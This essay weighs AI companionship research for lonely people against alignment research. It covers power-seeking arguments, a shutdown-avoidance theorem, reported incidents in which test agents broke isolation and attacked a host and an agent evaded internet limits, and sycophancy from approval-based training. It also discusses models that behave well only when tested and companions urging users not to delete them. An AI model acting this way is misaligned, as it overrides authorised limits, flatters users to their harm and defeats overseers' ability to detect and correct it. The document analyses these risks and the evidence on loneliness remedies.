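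The reply is that companies profit from engagement, which is not the same as wellbeing. A man who talks to an app for four hours every night is a good customer. If the app helps him join a choir and make friends, and he then cancels his subscription, it has done him more good but the company loses money. Competition might therefore produce companions that make each evening more bearable without making their users less lonely in the long run.

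I think the reply is right, so the market argument counts against funding another companion but not against the foundation's trial, which companies have little reason to pay for. Companies do have to do some alignment work, because customers want an assistant that does what they ask, but they have less reason to pay for preventing failures that would appear only in much more capable systems or would mostly hurt people other than their customers.

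Finally, some supporters say that aligned advanced AI could later relieve loneliness and many other problems. Bostrom's 2026 paper doesn't mention loneliness, but it predicts cures for Alzheimer's disease and the repair of ailing joints. An 80-year-old who stopped seeing her friends because she could no longer manage the stairs might benefit more from new knees than from a chatbot. However, Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have an operation, to show that waiting also does harm. About 170,000 people die every day. Many of the isolated people over 75 whom the companionship team wants to help would die before such treatments arrived, and even perfectly aligned AI might not be used to help the survivors.

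### Would AI systems seek that much power?

All of this assumes that a catastrophe is reasonably likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the leading arguments that it is. He argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He also argues that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. In his argument, some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts the overall risk at more than 10%.

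In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the inference that misaligned AI systems would seek power. Carlsmith and others argue that agents with very different goals will pursue power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

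Thorstad accepts that training can produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys as well. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. But that agent was a very simple system. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

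Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It concerns an agent that can either shut down, which leaves it in a single state forever, or carry on, which keeps many states within its reach. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, more favour carrying on than shutting down. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that agents will tend to resist shutdown. Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most shuffles would now favour Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to remove, or we can learn little about the goals that training produces by counting possible goals.

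I find this convincing as a criticism of the theorem, but Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. A model can explain why an action is wrong and still do it while working on a task, and events in 2026 made that worry more concrete.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. According to the Press Trust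 of India, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic, a rival developer, released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and rated its misalignment risk as "low".

These events support the earlier steps of Carlsmith's argument. Companies build capable systems that exceed their instructions, and may not notice immediately when this happens. But the events provide little evidence for the later steps. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking control over humanity. OpenAI could still contain its agents, halt training and withhold a model. Even several such incidents would not let anyone estimate the probability of extinction.

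Anthropic's rating doesn't prove safety either, because it is a developer's judgement of its own product. It also concerns a current model, while the argument is mostly about more capable successors, so someone could accept the rating and still expect a catastrophe in 20 years.

Thorstad's paper shows that two well-known arguments fail to establish the danger, but not that the danger is negligible. He replies, in effect, that because policymakers give existential risk so much attention, the arguments for it should be correspondingly strong. Price would instead put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. Thorstad's standard seems fair for a ban on advanced AI, because people would lose a great deal under a ban, but too demanding for a $2 million grant to find out whether models hide what they can do.

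### Does alignment research lower the risk?

Someone could accept all of Carlsmith's argument and still doubt that the foundation's six researchers would make any difference. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is a judgement. They calculate that bednets would save more lives than AI safety work if there were only 10^14 people to come, the risk of catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. They consider this combination unreasonable, but acknowledge that this is contentious.

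Alignment research could make things worse. A method that makes models behave well in ordinary use might lead companies to release dangerous ones sooner. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is plausible, but it only shows that the expected benefit is positive, and a funder who counts only people alive today needs it to be well above zero.

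Their suggestion that funders can pay for information is more helpful. If nobody knows which kinds of safety work are effective, finding out could improve all later funding decisions. The alignment team's proposal would partly serve this purpose. Suppose its researchers found that no available test could reliably detect whether a model was concealing an ability. Developers and governments that rely on such tests would learn that a reassuring result is weaker evidence than they had thought, even though the finding would not make any model safer.

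The field is also less neglected than it was. Greaves and MacAskill describe neglectedness as crucial to their argument. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on the problem, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute alone received over $600 million in 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. An extra $2 million probably buys less than it did in 2020, unless it funds work that nobody else would.

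## The case that the two agendas are one problem

The foundation's choice would be easier if the same research could make AI companions better for lonely people and advanced AI safer. Some researchers think much of the work could do both. They argue that a chatbot that flatters a lonely user and a powerful system that pursues the wrong goal fail in the same way, because developers trained each on an easily measured stand-in for what they wanted. Others argue that today's AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely even if nobody ever builds a superhuman system. The evidence for the first argument is much stronger.

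### How training on approval goes wrong

When developers train a chatbot to favor replies that score well, part of the score can come from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often moments after reading a reply. Those clicks indicate whether users liked the reply, but not whether it did them any good, which may depend on what they do the following week.

Suppose a widower tells his companion chatbot that his sister has insulted him and that he is finished with her. In style A, the chatbot agrees that she behaved badly and says he deserves better. In style B, it sympathises, asks what she might have meant, and suggests ringing her. Suppose also that 80% of users in his position approve of A and 60% approve of B, but that after a month A has lowered their life satisfaction by 0.2 points on a 0–10 scale and B has raised it by 0.3.

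The chatbot starts by using each style half the time. As a simplified version of training, let each round multiply a style's share by its approval rate and then rescale the shares so that they add up to 100%. After one round, the share of A is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

After ten rounds it is about 95%. Average approval has risen from 70% to 79%, which looks like progress to the company. But the average effect on users has fallen from a gain of 0.05 points to a loss of 0.17.

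This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the reply that people prefer today is the one that leaves them worse off later. The company could also correct it by adding the one-month effect, multiplied by some weight, to the approval rate. With these numbers, B scores higher once the weight exceeds 0.4. But the effect is hard to measure. The widower's month contains hundreds of replies, a birthday and perhaps a bout of flu, and the company would have to work out which of them changed how he felt.

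Alignment researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. A standard example is a cleaning robot that learns to knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. The fear is that a far more capable system would exploit a similar gap between its score and what its designers wanted, with much worse results.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

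The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is similar to the widower's case but less clear-cut, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and changes to the chatbot's use of memory and recent data may also have contributed.

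Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But a model that has learned to please people will do well in tests of whether users like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before launch, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease.

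OpenAI's own guidelines prohibited the model from being sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that clearly had different goals from the ones it wanted. "Goals" may be too strong a word for a tendency to flatter, but OpenAI did train a model to behave in a way it had explicitly ruled out. It has since promised to block launches over such problems, even when user data look good.

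### How far approval is to blame

If people generally preferred flattery, the problem would arise wherever developers trained models on human choices. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested for this preference in three collections of such choices. The researchers, most of them at Meta, graded how far each reply validated the user's claim. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was also often strongest where the user was right, and agreement in those cases isn't sycophancy.

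The results were less reassuring on the subjects people bring to a companion. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies in open conversations. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study their differing values, the margin was slightly negative. People's approval therefore seems a less reliable guide when they are involved in the dispute themselves.

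Memory makes inappropriate agreement worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the question, such agreement rose by about seven percentage points. The users were invented, and each model gave only one reply. Still, remembering the user is a large part of a companion's appeal.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them worked. They looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

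In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got more approval than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values on the AI's advice, often because they regretted it. But ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, and people who don't know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to complain about it.

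Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will favour and whose scores are used in training. Picking the replies it scored highest didn't change the share of harmful ones much. That counts against the idea that training must amplify whatever users like in the moment. But the model had been trained to favour honest and harmless replies, and using it still didn't reliably remove the problem, at least on prompts the researchers had written to provoke it.

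### Measuring and reducing sycophancy

Researchers need a way to tell flattery from deserved agreement. *SyPS* (2026) describes a set of tests that uses posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. If the forum judged a poster to be in the wrong and a model clears them, the model counts as sycophantic, though the forum may sometimes be mistaken.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures sycophancy by giving a model the same content with the user leaning one way and then the other, and recording how much the model's agreement shifts. This method doesn't require a correct answer. Telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider how they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite brought the measure close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence.

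Another approach changes the model itself. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports reducing sycophancy in two small models by correcting a few of their internal units, using very little data. But no remedy seems to work best everywhere. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) finds that success depends on the model and the kind of pressure, and cites earlier work in which sycophancy built up over a conversation. These tests barely cover the kind of pressure a companion is under when someone talks to it every night for six months.

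The tests also measure what the chatbot writes, not how the user fares. A companion could score perfectly on all of them even if the widower enjoys its company so much that he never rings his sister.

### When an AI changes what people want

Now suppose the widower's wishes can change, and a month of constant agreement makes him less patient with anything else. His chance of approving of A rises to 90% and his chance of approving of B falls to 40%, so training favours A even more strongly. The company could ask him at the end of the month which style he prefers, but he would choose A, partly because A has changed him.

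*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that most alignment research overlooks this possibility. That research usually treats a person's goals as stable and independent of the AI meant to serve them. In a long relationship, the AI can affect what the person wants and how they judge its replies. Socioaffective alignment means making an AI serve a user's long-run interests while taking this mutual influence into account.

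They call the corresponding failure social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues, like flattery or signs of affection, to change a user's preferences or perceptions. The change earns the AI a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

Kirk and colleagues also connect companionship with the problem of switching an AI off. Alignment researchers want systems that people can correct or shut down without resistance. Replika chatbots have urged users not to delete the app, and some people have grieved when a companion service closed. If millions of users were attached to a model that turned out to be dangerous, its maker might hesitate to withdraw it, even if the model did not resist.

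But not every change in preferences is harmful. A good friend might persuade the widower to care less about winning arguments, and he might be glad of it. The paper asks whether a companion should satisfy users' immediate wishes or challenge them for their later benefit, how users can make choices that are truly their own, and how to weigh AI companionship against human friendship. It acknowledges that legitimate influence is hard to distinguish from undue influence. The question is as much philosophical as technical, and better training methods won't settle it.

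The paper is mainly a theoretical argument, and it notes that researchers have rarely studied such changes in real users. Some of its authors later ran the British trial, which lasted a month. That may be long enough to detect a change in mood but too short to detect a change in what someone wants from other people.

### Present systems as a risk factor

The second argument relies on Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, so it doesn't depend on companions and advanced AI failing in the same way. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens our ability to respond to one, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push governments to build or use worse weapons.

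In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply this idea to existing AI and describe several ways the technology could lead to disaster. Rivalry between states over AI could raise the risk of nuclear war and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Surveillance technology could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Social media recommendation algorithms that maximise engagement could spread false information and divide the public, leaving a country less able to deal with a deadly pandemic.

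None of these routes involves companionship or loneliness. The paper appeared a few months before ChatGPT, but its account of social media suggests a route that does. An AI companion that confirms whatever its user already believes could divide people as a news feed does, with the added influence of a trusted friend. This is plausible, but the same definition of a risk factor could cover many other things that weaken a society, such as a badly run newspaper. The argument would need some estimate of how much companions add to the risk before it could affect the foundation's decision. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no numbers and describe their work as only a first step.

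### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives companionship a more definite place. It describes an existential catastrophe in which no AI system sets out to seize power. The paper argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of them can function without people. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to educate them and listen to them.

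If AI systems did most of the work, the state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't, and the winners could spend their profits on lobbying against any restriction. Each loss of people's influence would make the next one harder to prevent. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land or food, even though the economy was very rich.

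AI companions would contribute by taking over roles that people now fill for one another, including friend, adviser, partner and therapist. They can offer more patience and affection than most people can easily get from others. Kulveit and colleagues say this isn't obviously bad in itself, but expect it to leave people less able to steer their own culture. They propose tracking how common and how deep these relationships become, and a study of companionship could help with that.

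This argument depends mostly on the economy, though. It is hard to see how people would lose control of civilisation by confiding in chatbots if they kept their jobs and their political power. And saving their friendships wouldn't be enough to get control back if they lost their jobs and political power.

The scenario also creates a conflict between the two agendas. A companion that made people happier would spread faster than one that made them miserable, so better companions could speed up the replacement of human relationships. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because the danger comes from competition across society. By the same reasoning, making each companion good for its user would not be enough either. A government worried about gradual disempowerment might restrict companions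 that help lonely people.

### Failures that nobody can report

The two agendas do share a mechanism, but it covers only part of what alignment researchers fear. Researchers can detect harm to wellbeing by studying the people who use a chatbot. Even if the widower doesn't realise his companion has misled him, his sister may notice, and a trial can compare his loneliness with that of someone who got phone calls instead.

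A more capable system might behave well whenever it detected a test and differently when it didn't. Users would have no reason to give it a thumbs-down. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update quickly because the flattery was obvious, the company still had the earlier version, and the model did nothing to stop the change. That success is weak evidence that developers could correct a system that concealed its faults.

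Some methods should still transfer from one agenda to the other. A company that will delay a launch because a tester is uneasy is better placed to deal with either kind of failure. Comparing a model's answers to opposite framings of a question could help supervisors who don't know the right answer, although a model that detected the comparison could keep its answers consistent. Techniques for finding and correcting the units inside a model that produce a behaviour look more promising, since they don't rely only on what the model writes. Researchers can check whether a correction for flattery has worked because they can recognise flattery, but they have no such check for a fault they have never observed. A technique that works in a small model may also fail in a much larger one.

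Other methods serve only one of the purposes. Researchers can't use a year of loneliness questionnaires to find out whether a model is hiding what it can do, or make people over 75 less lonely by testing whether a model can copy itself across the internet.

A team that trained a chatbot on how its users were doing a month later, instead of on their clicks, would be a good example of work that serves both agendas, unlike either of the foundation's applicants. The team would have to find out, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings, whether the chatbot had learned to help people or only to get them to give better answers on the follow-up questionnaire.

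## How much harm loneliness does and what reduces it without AI

The value of an AI companion that relieves loneliness depends partly on whether loneliness shortens people's lives as well as making them unhappy, and on whether a volunteer on the telephone could relieve it equally well. Researchers were studying both questions long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

### How researchers measure loneliness

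Some surveys ask people directly whether they feel lonely, while others ask indirectly, about the experiences that make up loneliness. The best-known indirect questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 questions. A short version has three: how often people feel that they lack companionship, how often they feel left out, and how often they feel isolated from others. "Hardly ever" scores one point, "some of the time" two and "often" three, so totals run from 3 to 9. None of the three questions contains the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Nicolaisen and Thorsen (2014) found more loneliness among women than men when the questions were direct, and more among men when they were indirect.

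The polling company Gallup asks people whether they felt lonely "a lot" the previous day, according to Inter Press Service. This measures something closer to momentary loneliness (how lonely a person feels right now) than to lasting loneliness (how lonely they generally are over weeks or months).

The cutoff for counting someone as lonely makes an even bigger difference. Social Justice Ireland's *Reframing Loneliness as a Public Health Issue* reports that in 2023, 3.9% of people in Ireland felt lonely often or always, 9.9% some of the time and 12.1% occasionally. Depending on the cutoff, the loneliness rate could therefore be reported as 4%, 14% or 26%. *Breaking the vicious cycle* reports that 80% of under-18s and 40% of over-65s feel lonely at least sometimes. Surkalim and colleagues (2022), who counted only severe or frequent loneliness, found it in 3% to 7% of adults in Northern Europe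 and 8% to 24% in Eastern Europe.

The most widely quoted figures come from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) estimates that one in six people worldwide felt lonely between 2014 and 2023. *World Population Day 2025* (2025) reports that the rates were highest among the young, at 20.9% for ages 13 to 17 and 17.4% for ages 18 to 29. WHO estimates that nearly one in four people in lower-income countries are lonely. So the people over 75 whom the companionship team wants to help are not the loneliest group, although the isolated among them may be much lonelier than average for their age.

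Loneliness seems to be rising among young adults. Buecker and colleagues (2021) combined 345 samples of young adults and found that loneliness increased by 0.56 standard deviations over 43 years. An increase of this size would make the average young adult today lonelier than about 71% of young adults at the start of the period. Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge also report that loneliness at school rose in 36 of 37 countries after 2012, which they attribute largely to smartphones and social media. But most of the 43 years Buecker and colleagues studied passed before smartphones existed, so phones can't easily explain the whole increase. For the population as a whole, WHO calls the historical increase in social disconnection "hypothesized".

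### Cigarettes and 871,000 deaths

In 2023 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, compared a lack of social connection to smoking 15 cigarettes a day, according to Health Policy Watch's *Loneliness, social isolation linked to 871,000 annual deaths, WHO finds*. The comparison goes back to a meta-analysis by Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton (2010), which combined 148 studies of about 309,000 people and found that those with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving the study period. But the studies' measures of relationships included marriage, the size of people's social networks and the help they received, as well as loneliness.

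Holt-Lunstad and colleagues (2015) later examined loneliness, social isolation and living alone separately in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. After adjusting for other differences between people, they found that loneliness was associated with a 26% higher likelihood of death, social isolation with 29% and living alone with 32%. The link between loneliness and death is therefore weaker than the comparison with cigarettes suggests.

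WHO estimates that loneliness accounted for about 871,000 deaths a year between 2014 and 2019. Researchers usually make such estimates with a formula for the share of deaths that would not occur if a risk disappeared:

share of deaths = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed to the risk, and R is their likelihood of dying divided by everyone else's. If one person in six is lonely and R is 1.26, the share is about 4%, or 2.3 million of the roughly 55 million deaths in the world each year. WHO's figure is much lower and corresponds to an R of about 1.10 for the same proportion of lonely people.

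The formula also assumes that loneliness causes all of the extra deaths. If half of them were due to illnesses that make people lonely, the estimate would fall by about half. WHO describes loneliness as "leading to" the deaths in its plain-language summary, but only as "linked to" them in its news release, *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025).

### How much of the association is causal

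A woman with heart failure may stop visiting friends because she gets out of breath, become lonely, and die of heart failure. Her death would strengthen the association between loneliness and mortality even if loneliness did her no physical harm. The World Economic Forum's *Social isolation is linked to higher mortality rates and illness* (2019) concludes that loneliness very likely affects health, but that no credible experiment has shown by how much.

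Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, tried to separate cause from association in three ways. They used data from UK Biobank, which recruited about 500,000 British adults aged 38 to 73. First they compared people who often felt lonely with people who didn't, adjusting for income, education and other differences, and then also for long-standing illness and childhood adversity. Next they compared siblings, who share much of their upbringing and many of their genes. Finally they used Mendelian randomisation, which relies on genes because illness and poverty can't change the ones a person inherits. If people with genetic variants that make loneliness more likely also develop more of some disease, loneliness may be helping to cause it. This inference fails if the variants affect the disease by another route.

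All three methods linked loneliness to more depression and self-harm, and to less happiness. The genetic analysis also found effects of depression on loneliness, so each may make the other worse. The two are hard to tell apart genetically. *Elucidating the genetic basis of social interaction and isolation* found a genetic correlation of 0.84 between loneliness and depressive symptoms, where 1 would mean complete overlap. Martin warns in *Understanding the relationship between loneliness, substance use traits and psychiatric disorders* that such an overlap may make loneliness look more like a cause than it is.

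Lonely participants were more likely to die during the study than their siblings who weren't lonely, but the genetic estimate was too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect on mortality. Hilliard and colleagues found no consistent effect on coronary artery disease, stroke or type 2 diabetes. Once they allowed for disability and childhood adversity, they could no longer distinguish the associations with stroke and diabetes from chance. They did find that loneliness made people more likely to have two or more health conditions, but that measure includes mental illness.

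An earlier genetic study, which Hilliard and colleagues set out to improve on, found evidence that loneliness contributed to only six of 26 conditions, including depression, asthma and sleep apnoea. Factors such as income, health habits, existing depression and other illnesses explained more than 79% of the study's associations between loneliness and disease. Loneliness may still have caused some of the harm attributed to those factors. If a man drinks more because he is lonely and damages his liver, adjusting for his drinking will hide some of the harm loneliness did. But some causation probably runs the other way. *Elucidating the genetic basis of social interaction and isolation* and *Phenome-wide investigation of health outcomes associated with genetic predisposition to loneliness* both found evidence that a higher body mass index makes people lonelier.

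Loneliness therefore probably worsens mental health, but nobody yet knows how much of the 26% would disappear if lonely people stopped being lonely. UK Biobank can't settle this because its volunteers are healthier and better off than most British people, and because Hilliard and colleagues had only one yes-or-no question to identify who was lonely.

### What helps lonely people

Masi and colleagues (2011) sorted remedies for loneliness into four types: teaching social skills, providing support, creating opportunities to meet people, and changing how lonely people think about others. In randomised trials, the average remedy reduced loneliness by only 0.2 standard deviations (SD), which would leave the average participant less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group. An earlier review of 302 social and behavioural programmes, covering many other problems, found an average effect of 0.5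 SD.

Interventions that tried to change how people think worked best, with an effect of about 0.6 SD, while the other types each averaged less than 0.2. Only four trials tested this approach, so its advantage is uncertain, but it is plausible because loneliness can make people watch for signs of rejection, often without realising it. Suppose a widower says hello to a neighbour who doesn't answer because she is a little deaf. He concludes that she dislikes him and avoids her, so he never learns the real reason. If he joined a lunch club, he could misread people there in the same way. Cognitive behavioural therapy would teach him to notice when he jumps to a conclusion like this and to look for evidence against it. Masi and colleagues add that lonely people who meet each other may not become friends, because their expectations and behaviour can put each other off.

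More recent reviews report larger effects. *Tackling social disconnection*, a 2024 review of earlier reviews, includes a meta-analysis of 54 studies in which remedies reduced loneliness by 0.47 SD in the short term. The effect was 0.60 SD among people aged 65 and over, about twice that among younger people. Group programmes reduced loneliness by 0.53 SD and individual ones by 0.31 SD, though the margins of error overlap. This is consistent with Masi and colleagues, because a group can also help its members question their assumptions about other people.

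*What works to reduce loneliness*, a 2025 review of 101 programmes, also ranks psychological treatment first. Loneliness fell by 0.79 standard deviations with psychological treatment, 0.50 with more social interaction and 0.34 with social support. But these figures compare the same people before and after a programme, and people who join at their loneliest often improve anyway. In one trial of a 12-week friendship course for women over 55, loneliness fell by 4% among those who took the course and by 3% among those who didn't.

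Randomised trials avoid this problem, but their averages can still be unreliable. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* combined 16 trials and found an effect of 0.65 SD, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 1.26. One trial reported an effect of 8.81 SD, which is implausibly large for a psychological treatment. The six trials with later follow-up showed no reliable lasting benefit. For older adults, *The Role of Psychological Interventions in the Mental Health* combined seven studies and got either 0.11 or 1.08 SD, depending on the method. The method that produced 0.11 assumes that every study measured the same effect, so the largest studies get most of the weight. The other method allows the effect to vary between studies, which gives small studies more influence.

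Befriending, in which a volunteer regularly visits or calls, is the existing remedy most like the phone calls in the foundation's proposed trial. A review by Mead and colleagues found that it reduced depressive symptoms by 0.27 SD in the short term and 0.18 SD in the long term, so the companionship team would be comparing its chatbot with something that probably helps a little. There is also little evidence on technology of any kind. *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,089 records and found only seven suitable randomised trials, with 580 participants in total.

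### Why a cheap remedy would matter

One effective altruist's preliminary assessment scored loneliness out of five on the movement's three factors, with 4 to 4.5 for importance, 3 to 3.5 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability. The tractability score was low because existing remedies seemed expensive and didn't work consistently. Many programmes also fail to recruit lonely people.

Human company is hard to supply on a large scale. According to the assessment, about 1.9 million British adults are often or always lonely. Visiting each of them for an hour a week would take about 50,000 full-time workers, not counting travel. Bauer, Knapp and Perkins (2011) modelled a befriending scheme with 12 weekly visits to lonely or isolated people over 50 and found that for every £85 spent, Britain's health service would save about £40 within a year. The scheme wouldn't pay for itself, but it could still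 be worthwhile for the people it comforted.

A chatbot needs no volunteers, so even an effect as small as Masi and colleagues' 0.2 SD could do a lot of good in total if it lasted. But if lonely people's expectations are part of the problem, a chatbot that agreed with the widower about his neighbour could make him lonelier.

### Unhappiness may outweigh the deaths

Lost life satisfaction may be a much larger part of the burden of loneliness than the deaths, which get most of the attention. Peytrignet and colleagues (2020) found in one British survey that people who were often or always lonely rated their lives almost two points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who were never lonely. In a second survey, where they could adjust for people's life satisfaction in earlier years, the gap was 1.1 points for people who were often lonely and 0.4 for those who were lonely some of the time.

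From these gaps, the same preliminary assessment calculates that Britain loses between 8.6 million and 16.8 million WELLBYs a year to loneliness. The lower figure contains two mistakes. It uses a count of often-lonely people that is twice the one used for the higher figure, and it gives 4 million people times 0.4 points as 4.4 million instead of 1.6 million. Correcting both mistakes reduces the lower figure to about 3.7 million.

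If the one person in six whom WHO counts as lonely, about 1.3 billion people, each lost only 0.4 points of life satisfaction, the world would lose more than 500 million WELLBYs a year. The 871,000 deaths would add only about 65 million, if each took away ten years of life and each year were worth 7.5 WELLBYs, the value that Layard and colleagues (2020) use. Applying British figures to the whole world is crude, but each death would have to take away about 80 years of life to match the lost satisfaction.

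Evidence on how much more satisfied people become when their loneliness falls would therefore change the estimated burden most. The second survey suggests that part of the satisfaction gap was there already, and the genetic evidence suggests that depression causes some loneliness. If depression explains most of the gap, a remedy for loneliness could greatly reduce people's scores on the UCLA scale but leave them almost as dissatisfied with their lives as before.

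## Randomised trials of AI companionship and loneliness

Loneliness may lead people to download companion apps, so a survey that finds users lonelier than other people can't show how the app affected them. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who talks to a chatbot. Several teams have now done so, and their results appear to conflict. One team found that a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did. Others found no effect, and in the largest trial, daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier over four weeks.

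### Relief after a conversation

The most favourable evidence comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness as much as talking to a stranger did, and more than watching YouTube videos. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, it also worked better than keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for practical tasks. In their week-long study, participants consistently felt less lonely after using the companion.

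De Freitas and colleagues built the chatbot for these tests on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It remembered only the last 40 messages. It paused before replying and displayed a notice that "Jessie" was writing. Today's chatbots converse far better, so if conversational skill matters, they may relieve loneliness more than this one did.

De Freitas and colleagues proposed that the chatbot relieved loneliness because people felt heard, or sensed that someone was listening and understood them. They took the idea from research on human relationships, including a study in which four weeks of empathetic phone calls made people less lonely. In their own data, feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. In another of their studies, neither talking about oneself nor being distracted was enough to account for the reduction.

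Feeling heard is a plausible explanation for why chatbots relieve loneliness, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that they do relieve it. Researchers can randomly assign people to a caring or an indifferent chatbot, but not to feeling heard. Someone who enjoyed a chat may report feeling both understood and less lonely, even if neither feeling caused the other.

These results also concern momentary loneliness. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 60 out of 100 every evening before she opens the app and at 50 when she closes it, and is back at 60 by the next evening. A researcher who questions her before and after every chat for a week will accurately record seven reductions of ten points. But her lasting loneliness has not changed, as a researcher would find by comparing only her ratings before the first and last chats.

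### Texting a classmate instead

Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* reports a trial of whether daily relief from loneliness accumulates. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* also describes the trial, which Li ran at the University of British Columbia with 296 students in their first semester. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a first-year student they didn't know, and others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate their feelings and check in on them. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

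The students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15. Only those who had texted another student were less lonely the second time, by about 9% according to 404 Media. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing. Petrova (2026) reports that students in both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day, so the greater benefit of texting a person didn't come from sending more messages.

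Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did. If feeling heard were enough to reduce lasting loneliness, Sam should have done at least as well. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and the students responded in kind more often when texting a person. But the trial didn't vary whether students could give support, so this explanation is still a guess.

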